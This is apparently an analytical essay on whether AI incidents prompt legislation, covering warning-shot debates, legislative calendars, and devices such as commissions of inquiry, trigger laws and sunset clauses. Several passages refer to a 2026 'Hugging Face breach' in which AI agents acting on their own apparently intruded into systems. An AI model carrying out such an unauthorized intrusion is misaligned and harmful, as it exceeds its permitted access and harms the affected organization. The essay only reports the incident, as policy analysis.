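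The test also cannot easily separate prediction from memory, since a model may have read about a bill's fate during training. To rule this out, researchers need measures decided after training ended. Adoptions are known at once, but a bill fails for certain only when its legislature adjourns, up to two years later. Le and colleagues found only three recent failures that met this condition: one vetoed state bill and two withdrawn international measures. They left a test of adoption fully protected against memory out of their main results.

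Sixty-eight forecasts have been recorded and will be checked after this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the measures they cover become law as rarely as earlier AI bills in Congress, fewer than two will pass, so the results will provide little evidence of whether the models can recognize a coming law. The benchmark also starts from measures that someone has already written. Forecasting a policy window would require predicting when a stalled bill's chances will rise.

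### Do warning shots move governments?

Much of the disagreement about AI incidents is about *p*, the share of incidents that lead to action. Participants in the 2023 workshop repeatedly argued that a warning shot could win support for proposals outside the political mainstream. Some respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a global catastrophe.

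*AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) describes a June 2026 conference where speakers discussed which shocks might lead governments to regulate AI. Simon MacDougall, a privacy specialist, said that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation," and pointed to timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine. The panel singled out cyberattacks, harm to children and failures of critical infrastructure. Eleven states had already passed chatbot laws by that month, which supported the prediction about harm to children. The prediction about cyberattacks was tested a month later, and the result so far has been bills but no federal law.

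Researchers who favor an immediate halt to frontier AI development are more doubtful. In a post from July 2026 or later (it mentions a cyberattack on Minnesota water utilities that month), they proposed eight criteria for a successful warning shot. They did not grade a case in which AI agents act on their own, so the ratings below are a rough attempt to grade one such case, the Hugging Face breach.

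| Criterion | What it requires | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually happens | Yes |
| Timely | Governments still have time to prevent worse | Unknown |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Weakly; nobody died |
| Sudden | People experience it as a single moment | Yes, though more incidents followed |
| Unexpected | It changes what people believe | For some |
| Attributed | People see AI as the cause | Yes, within five days |
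| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | In part |
| Response available | A credible policy has advocates ready | Bills, but no agreed text |

The researchers doubt that the usual candidates for a triggering event would do much better. People might never learn that AI had helped to create a pandemic, and governments might respond to one by using more AI to develop vaccines. Impressive military uses would encourage investment. A cyberattack on infrastructure could frighten people, but the public might want better AI defenses rather than less AI. The researchers contrast the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack, which caused fuel shortages in the United States without touching the pipeline's controls, with more sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's power grid that few outsiders remember. By that reasoning, the Hugging Face breach was less likely to prompt legislation because it barely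 disrupted anyone's daily life.

Laws have passed after events that failed some of these eight criteria. The Take It Down Act, for example, followed an incident that most people heard about months later. Any list of eight criteria makes success look improbable, because an event with an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each one would meet all eight only 17 percent of the time. These criteria fit a demand as large as halting AI development better than they fit a reporting rule.

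Before the breach, a campaigner for a pause in AI development raised a different objection, arguing that people recognize a warning only if they already have an explanation of what it means. Suppose an AI system in charge of medical equipment kills thousands of patients. Hospitals might at first blame power failures or faulty software, and much of the public would have moved on by the time investigators found the cause. That confusion didn't arise in July 2026, because OpenAI accepted responsibility within five days. The claim about needing a prior explanation fits the record better, since two of the first legislators to respond, Obernolte and Trahan, had published their draft six weeks before the disclosure and so already had a view of what such an incident meant.

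Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, also wrote before the breach. His objections concern how politics works, and events since July have tested them unevenly:

- *Near misses don't count.* He expected harms that almost happened to attract little political attention. The breach was a real intrusion, though it caused far less damage than a catastrophe, and it led to two House bills within a week of its disclosure. It shows that an incident can reach Congress without deaths, but it isn't a direct test of a near miss.
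- *The role of AI emerges too late.* That was wrong in this case, but only because the developer could identify its own agents. A criminal who used AI would have every reason to hide it.
- *The wrong issue benefits.* There is some support for this. By early December the AI measures closest to passage concerned chip exports, although a separate scandal had helped them.
- *There is only one shot.* Leicht expected the first major shock to fix people's positions, so that later ones would matter less. Only another serious incident can test this.

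The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that an AI much more capable than humans would probably kill everyone. Its online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), says such a system would leave no chance to recover, so any survivable disaster would have to come from a weaker AI. Companies could then blame the person who misused it, or say the remedy was a smarter model. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect governments to respond badly to shocks. COVID-19 did not lead to a ban on the riskiest virus research, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak.

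They allow for one exception, in which officials who already wanted to stop the development of superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster to do so. After September 11, the United States similarly overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to. None of the six main proposals before Congress in September 2026 would have stopped the development of superintelligence, which fits their pessimism. But senators from both parties were negotiating over catastrophic risk that month, which doesn't fit their description of earlier warnings as having met "a collective shrug."

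Since the breach, some people worried about AI have also argued that governments may not need a disaster before they act. They say politicians can usually wait for one because their own lives aren't at stake, but an AI catastrophe could kill them too. They compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose power governments took seriously before anyone had detonated one. Three states did pass frontier AI laws without a disaster, but those laws required little of developers. Critics reply that most people form their beliefs about danger from vivid experience rather than from predictions.

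One breach can't settle the dispute, because nearly everyone in it predicts what may happen but not how often. They could make their disagreement testable by stating, before the next incident, how likely a particular legislature is to pass a particular kind of law within a year of that incident.

### What the calendar can tell in advance

Howlett found that policy windows tied to scheduled events were the most common, though his evidence was weak. Unlike incidents, many of these events have known dates:

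| Date | Event | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 3, 2027 | A new Congress begins | Unfinished bills die, and new committee chairs can schedule hearings |
| April 1, 2027 | New York's budget is due | The state passed its chatbot rules in a budget |
| Late 2027 | Congress usually completes its annual defense bill | Supporters can try to attach AI measures |
| December 2, 2027 | EU duties for high-risk AI systems begin | Companies may seek another delay beforehand |
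| 2028 | Illinois's audit requirement begins | Opponents may try to postpone it |
| September 30, 2028 | Federal aviation programs need renewal | Senators could offer AI amendments to the renewal bill |
| November 7, 2028 | Americans elect a president and Congress | A new president might sign bills that Trump would veto |

The start date of a law's duties is an opportunity for its opponents in particular, as it was in the EU and Colorado.

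One estimate puts the median time from incident to law at about eight months for the nine successful responses described earlier. If a law takes that long, and unexpected incidents are equally likely in every month of a two-year Congress, then a third of them, including the Hugging Face breach, will come too late for that Congress to pass a law in response.

Scheduled elections and departures also affect what legislators do beforehand. An article posted by Rep. Lieu's office listed the midterms among the reasons Democrats might hesitate to negotiate over the White House's AI framework, since they expected to win at least the House. A party that expects more power in January has a reason to wait, which can make legislation less likely before then. A sponsor's planned departure can have the opposite effect by setting a deadline. In August 2026, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,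 noted that Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose proposals on AI and children's online safety had stalled, would leave Congress after the midterms. Her successor may not take up those proposals.

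## Ways to prolong or reopen a window, and the evidence for each

A known date, such as the start of a new Congress, helps advocates only if legislators still care about the subject when that date arrives. Some methods aim to keep attention on the triggering event for longer. Others create a later occasion to legislate, so that a bill can pass after most people have stopped paying attention. Researchers have rarely tested these methods properly, by comparing similar events with and without them.

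### Commissions of inquiry

A commission of inquiry is a temporary panel that investigates an event and publishes a report recommending changes. Its hearings make news, and the report gives legislators a second occasion to act.

The political scientist Jordan Tama, in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), studied all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He separated crisis commissions, which the government creates after a disaster or scandal, from agenda commissions, which it creates in quiet times to advance a policy. According to a set of reviews of the book (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*), Tama measured a commission's success partly by whether the government adopted its main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also used ratings of its impact, from 1 to 5, by people who had served on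 it or dealt with its subject in government. The median rating was 2.95.

Crisis commissions had more impact than agenda commissions. Panels that the executive branch created did better than those Congress created, because they started sooner and agreed more easily. Narrow mandates worked better than broad ones. In Just Security's *How a January 6 Commission Can Succeed*, Tama adds that about two-thirds of commissions issued unanimous reports. The government adopted about half of the most important recommendations in unanimous reports and about a third of those in divided reports. Unanimity may not explain the whole difference, since a panel can reach agreement by recommending only what nobody opposes.

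The ratings are rough. Between two and twenty people rated each commission, with a median of six. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, points to a terrorism commission that scored 3.08 although the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the next year and a half. He thinks an intelligence commission he had worked for, which scored 2.78, had more lasting influence.

A larger problem is that Tama compared commissions only with one another, so his results don't show how much the commissions added. Comparing crises with and without commissions could also mislead, because politicians choose which crises to investigate.

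Light (2013), in *Investigations Done Right and Wrong*, rated 100 major investigations of the federal government between 1945 and 2012. He found that 25 percent of those run by commissions had a great deal of impact, compared with 13 percent of the rest. Only 16 investigations earned that rating, about six of them run by commissions, so the raw gap could easily be due to chance. Light's statistical model also favored commissions after he adjusted for other differences.

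Light found that an investigation's impact depended mainly on its durability, meaning whether its findings stayed relevant long enough for someone to act on them. Of the highly durable investigations, 43 percent had a great deal of impact, compared with none of the least durable. Light rated both durability and impact in hindsight, so the link may be partly circular. One of his examples is Representative Henry Waxman's investigation of the tobacco industry in the early 1990s. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco about fifteen years later, after the documents Waxman released had helped change public opinion and state attorneys general had sued the companies.

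The 9/11 Commission is the best-known case of an inquiry reopening a window. Congress created it in November 2002, 442 days after the attacks. The Council on Foreign Relations credits its creation to lobbying by victims' families, whom legislators could not ignore. The commission reported on July 22, 2004, and proposed a director of national intelligence to oversee the country's spy agencies. According to *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011), President Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees resisted at first, but public support changed their position. Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act on December 17, 148 days after the report and 1,193 days after the attacks.

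Comparison with an earlier inquiry into the same attacks makes the commission's influence more plausible. The House and Senate intelligence committees had investigated jointly, but some members dissented harshly and the committees' proposals attracted little public support. The commission was unanimous, and its members kept campaigning after it disbanded. But it reported less than four months before a presidential election, and Bush's opponent, John Kerry, quickly endorsed its recommendations. The idea of a single intelligence director also dated back to at least 1971. Congress weakened the proposal, withholding much of the authority over budgets and staff that the commission wanted the director to have.

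The Kemeny Commission had several features that Tama associates with success. President Carter appointed it two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, gave it a narrow subject, and received its report 216 days after the accident, on October 30, 1979. The commission recommended replacing the five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission with an agency under one administrator. Carter kept the five members but strengthened the chair, and he put the Federal Emergency Management Agency in charge of emergency planning around plants. The nuclear industry created its own inspection body that December, though it had begun planning one before the report. The inquiry therefore contributed more to executive and industry reforms than to a major new law.

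Inquiries can also postpone action. The Congressional Research Service (2026) counts more than 170 congressional commissions created since 1989, and reports the criticism that they take hard decisions out of Congress's hands and that policymakers mostly ignore their advice. Amy Zegart reviewed twelve panels on intelligence and counterterrorism from the decade before September 11 and found that most reached similar conclusions, but the government did little about them. A commission can also report too late to influence legislation. The commission on the 2008 financial crisis published its findings in January 2011, six months after the Dodd-Frank Act became law.

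A commission can still lead to reform even if a politician creates it to delay action. In February 2004 Bush created a commission on the faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons, mainly to relieve political pressure before the election. Its unanimous report the next year led him to reorganize parts of the FBI and the Justice Department over the objections of senior officials. Several officials told Tama that these changes would not have happened without the report.

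The closest AI example of such a commission is the expert group Governor Newsom enlisted after vetoing SB 1047. Its report shaped SB 53 a year later. A federal commission on the Hugging Face breach would take longer. If Congress created one in March 2027 and gave it eighteen months, it would report in September 2028, more than two years after the breach and about two months before a presidential election.

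### Drafts prepared in advance

Governments can also write an agreement before they need it. Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" AI agreements and sets three requirements for them:

1. Governments settle the core beforehand, including the scope, main obligations, wording and general approach to compliance.
2. They leave the rest adjustable, with separate modules that they can match to the crisis and a procedure for later amendments.
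3. They prepare to enforce the agreement through existing bodies, rather than waiting to build new ones.

Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, countries are phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Governments had proposed versions since 2009, and an American-led draft was ready years before enough countries would accept it. This is good evidence that a draft can remain useful after a long wait, but weak evidence about crises, because no sudden disaster preceded the agreement. The amendment also built on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty whose members already met every year and paid into a fund to help poorer countries comply. No AI treaty has comparable membership or institutions.

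The Department of Homeland Security is a better example of a proposal written before a shock and taken up after it. A commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman proposed a homeland security agency in early 2001, and hardly anyone noticed. After September 11, Senator Joseph Lieberman called the two men to testify and introduced a bill based on their proposal. Congress created the department in November 2002.

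Drafting a proposal in advance can also let a group set the starting point for legislation without controlling the result. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a blog post by the advocate gabsherm, traces the 2008 bank rescue to a three-page proposal that the US Treasury had drafted months earlier. Congress passed the rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed, but only after the House had voted down an earlier version and legislators had added many pages of conditions. Within weeks the Treasury was using the money to buy shares in banks instead of the troubled assets it had planned to buy. gabsherm also concedes that the laws in the post's examples came from relationships inside government. The examples are therefore weak evidence that drafts by outside groups would fare as well.

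A draft of the FRONTIER Act was ready in June, but the bill did not get a committee vote before the election. A draft can also go out of date, as the EU's 2021 AI Act proposal did after ChatGPT's release.

### Laws with built-in triggers

A trigger law specifies what will happen if a certain event occurs, so legislators don't have to agree on a response afterward. Such a law can appeal to people who disagree about the danger. If opponents think a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening, a rule that would cost them $1 billion after the disaster has an expected cost of only $10 million. The same rule is worth much more to supporters who think the disaster is likely.

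American banking law has used triggers since 1991. During the 1980s, regulators let insolvent savings institutions stay open, which increased the eventual cost to taxpayers. Congress responded with prompt corrective action, which imposes tighter restrictions as a bank's capital falls. Once capital drops to 2 percent of assets, regulators generally have 90 days to take control of the bank or close it, unless they decide another course would work better.

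A trigger works only if it measures the right thing. Silicon Valley Bank met the official standard for a "well capitalized" bank shortly before it failed in 2023, because that standard largely ignored losses from rising interest rates. A legislature can also weaken what a trigger sets off. In 2011 Congress scheduled automatic spending cuts to take effect if its members couldn't agree on a budget deal. The cuts began in 2013, and Congress then loosened the spending limits four times.

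For AI, Chatham House proposes emergency powers that would take effect automatically when conditions set in advance by governments are met. Officials could then quickly demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their operations, subject to courts and transparency rules. Choosing the conditions is difficult. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly not have met the FRONTIER Act draft's threshold for catastrophe. A much lower threshold could trigger emergency measures after minor failures, and companies would have a reason to hide incidents near the threshold.

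### Sunset clauses and must-pass bills

Sunset clauses and must-pass bills reopen a subject on a schedule. Romano wants sunset clauses so that Congress can correct laws it wrote in a crisis, but advocates of stronger rules can use the same deadline to push for them.

The Senate's 2015 votes on phone surveillance are unusually clear evidence that a deadline can help a bill pass. A bill to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had failed in November 2014, when 58 senators voted to take it up, two short of the 60 needed. On May 23, 2015, with the PATRIOT Act provisions about to expire, a similar bill won 57 votes and also failed. The provisions lapsed on June 1, and the next day the Senate passed the bill 67 to 32. The senators and the bill were the same as ten days earlier, so the lapse is the most likely reason for the change. But the deadline helped reformers because their opponents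 wanted to save the other surveillance powers in the bill.

Attaching a stalled proposal to a must-pass bill has a different advantage, because leaders will find time for that bill anyway. A cybersecurity commission reported in March 2020, and the next defense authorization enacted 25 of its recommendations, according to Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*. Both chambers had approved that bill before the public learned, in mid-December, that hackers had entered federal agencies through software from SolarWinds, so its passage in Congress didn't depend on that shock. The commission is an exception to Tama's finding that agenda commissions usually accomplish little.

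Congress can use a year-end bill to pass a response to a shock long after the event. On December 29, 2022, 722 days after rioters attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021, President Biden signed a spending bill that included new rules for counting electoral votes. The reform already had broad support in both parties, so including it in the spending bill may have sped up its passage without winning it more votes.

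The few people who negotiate the final text of these bills can drop a provision without a public vote, as they did with the chip measure in 2025. Opponents of regulation can also use these bills, as they did to weaken Dodd-Frank's derivatives rules.

### Compulsory incident reporting

A law that requires companies to report incidents can produce new events, any of which might return the subject to the agenda. The rule on reporting toxic emissions that followed the Bhopal gas leak had some of this effect. The government first published the factories' figures in 1989, and James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies named in the data lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value the day the figures came out. Supporters of stricter limits on toxic air pollution cited the totals, and Congress passed such limits in 1990. The limits were part of a much larger clean air bill that the president also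 wanted, so the figures weren't the only reason they passed.

Frequent reports may also make people pay less attention to each one. In 2002 California passed the first law requiring companies to notify people of data breaches, and by 2018 every state had one. Consumers now receive so many notices that they hardly notice another. Reports about AI systems could become equally routine, especially if the law covers minor malfunctions. Publishing individual accounts of the worst incidents and only totals for the rest might work better, though nobody has tested this for AI.

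Public attention also depends on whether incident reports are published. California's SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests and requires a state office to publish an anonymized summary each year, beginning in 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more candidly, and officials can still learn from the reports. But voters and most legislators won't learn of an incident soon after it happens unless someone else discloses it.

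### State laws and a select committee

States can keep an issue alive when Congress fails to act, and their pressure can lead to a stronger federal law, a weaker one or none. Differing state rules helped bring about the stronger federal chemicals law of 2016, but Congress answered California's strict spam law with a weaker federal one. All fifty states passed data breach laws, yet Congress still hadn't passed a general one more than twenty years after California did. Companies that support a federal frontier AI law may want its limits on state law more than its safety duties, so state pressure doesn't guarantee a strict standard.

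In November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado urged both candidates for Democratic leader in the Senate to create a select committee on AI, WFTV reported. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, supported the idea. Committees with different responsibilities now share the issue. A single committee could keep Congress on the subject by holding regular hearings, even without a new incident.

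Senators who led or expected to lead existing committees, and so could lose authority to the new one, were more cautious. Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see what the new committee would cover. Bernie Sanders, who expected to chair the committee on health, education and labor, didn't immediately endorse it. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Commerce chair, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense."

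House Speaker Nancy Pelosi tried a similar arrangement for climate change in 2007, creating a select committee that could hold hearings but not write bills, partly because established chairs defended their authority. The House passed a climate bill through its regular committees in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it, and a new Republican majority closed the select committee in 2011. An AI committee that could write bills would have more influence, but it might also become another veto point or part of a policy monopoly like the one that long protected nuclear power.

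### What shortens a window

A voluntary agreement can remove the reason for a law, especially when legislators asked for the agreement. After Senate hearings on violent video games in December 1993, Lieberman and other senators introduced a bill to create a federal commission to oversee game ratings if the industry didn't produce its own. The industry launched a rating system the following September, and the sponsors dropped the bill. The White House Accord didn't have the same effect.

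Competing crises shorten a window by taking up officials' time as well as news coverage. Five days after the Kemeny Commission reported, Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the hostages dominated American politics for more than a year. No one can know how much more Congress would have done about reactor safety without the hostage crisis. The best statistical evidence on competing news concerns disaster relief rather than legislation.

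Partisan sorting happens when people start to judge an event by which party it helps. After the January 6 attack on the Capitol, the House passed a bill to create an independent commission, but New England Public Media (2021) reported that more than 80 percent of House Republicans opposed it. They argued that committees and prosecutors were already investigating. The Senate vote to take up the bill was 54 to 35, short of the 60 votes needed. Tama had argued that commissions become more valuable as the parties grow further apart, because a panel can reach a compromise that elected politicians can't. The January 6 case shows the limit of that argument, since the parties must first agree to create the panel. As of September 2026, AI safety had not yet split the parties so clearly, and members of both were sponsoring bills.

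Recesses are easier to overcome, because a president can call Congress back and most governors can call a special session. But legislators who return may still disagree. In March 2023 a shooter killed six people at a Nashville school, and Tennessee's governor called a special session on public safety for that August. The legislature passed a few minor measures and no new gun restrictions. By the same reasoning, a longer session in September 2026 would not by itself have led senators to agree on a text.

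### Who gains from a longer window?

Prolonging public alarm may help whoever is best prepared, including people who want looser rules. For instance, Republican legislatures loosened gun rules after mass shootings. Chatham House warns that governments and companies that have not prepared for a crisis will have change imposed on them. gabsherm argues that the AI industry has already done much of this preparation, citing more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists and hundreds of millions of dollars in political spending. A longer window would give those lobbyists more time to shape the legislation.

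Keeping the public frightened also raises an ethical objection, because frightened people may accept rules they would reject after calmer thought. Advocates who rely on that fear have a reason to exaggerate. Leicht thought that AI safety advocates had already lost some credibility with officials because of overstated warnings.

Advocates can answer that, by Culpepper's argument about business and public attention, ending the alarm early would favor the companies that a law would regulate. They can also point out that a good inquiry replaces alarm with information. The 9/11 Commission's proposals responded to specific failures to share intelligence, which Congress could not have known in detail when it passed the PATRIOT Act.

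The objection applies most strongly to campaigns that keep people afraid. Must-pass bills, sunset clauses and triggers don't depend on fear. But few voters follow a defense bill or the renewal of an old law, so organized groups can bargain over them with little scrutiny. A trigger law avoids some of this if legislators debate it openly before anyone knows who will look bad after the next disaster. Commission findings and incident reports give both sides more facts if the government publishes them.

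### Grading the evidence

In the table, evidence is strong if a comparison largely separates the device's effect from that of the original shock. It is suggestive if there are documented cases but no such comparison, and absent if there is no clear case of the device leading to a law.

| Device | Evidence | Main support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission of inquiry | Suggestive | 9/11 Commission; Tama's 51 panels | No comparison with similar crises that had no commission |
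| Draft prepared in advance | Suggestive | Homeland Security; Kigali Amendment | Many drafts wait and never pass |
| Trigger law | Suggestive in banking, absent for AI | Rules for failing banks since 1991 | The trigger may measure the wrong thing |
| Sunset clause | Strong that a deadline can change votes, suggestive that it brings reform | Senate votes ten days apart in 2015 | One case; deadlines can also kill useful laws |
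| Must-pass bill | Suggestive | 25 cybersecurity recommendations in one defense bill | Negotiators can drop provisions privately |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Suggestive for pollution, absent for AI | Toxic emissions data before the 1990 limits | Reports may be confidential or become routine |
| State laws as pressure on Congress | Suggestive, with mixed results | Chemicals law of 2016 | Congress may pass a weaker law or none |
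| Select committee | Absent | The House climate committee held hearings | Its subject never produced a climate law while it existed |
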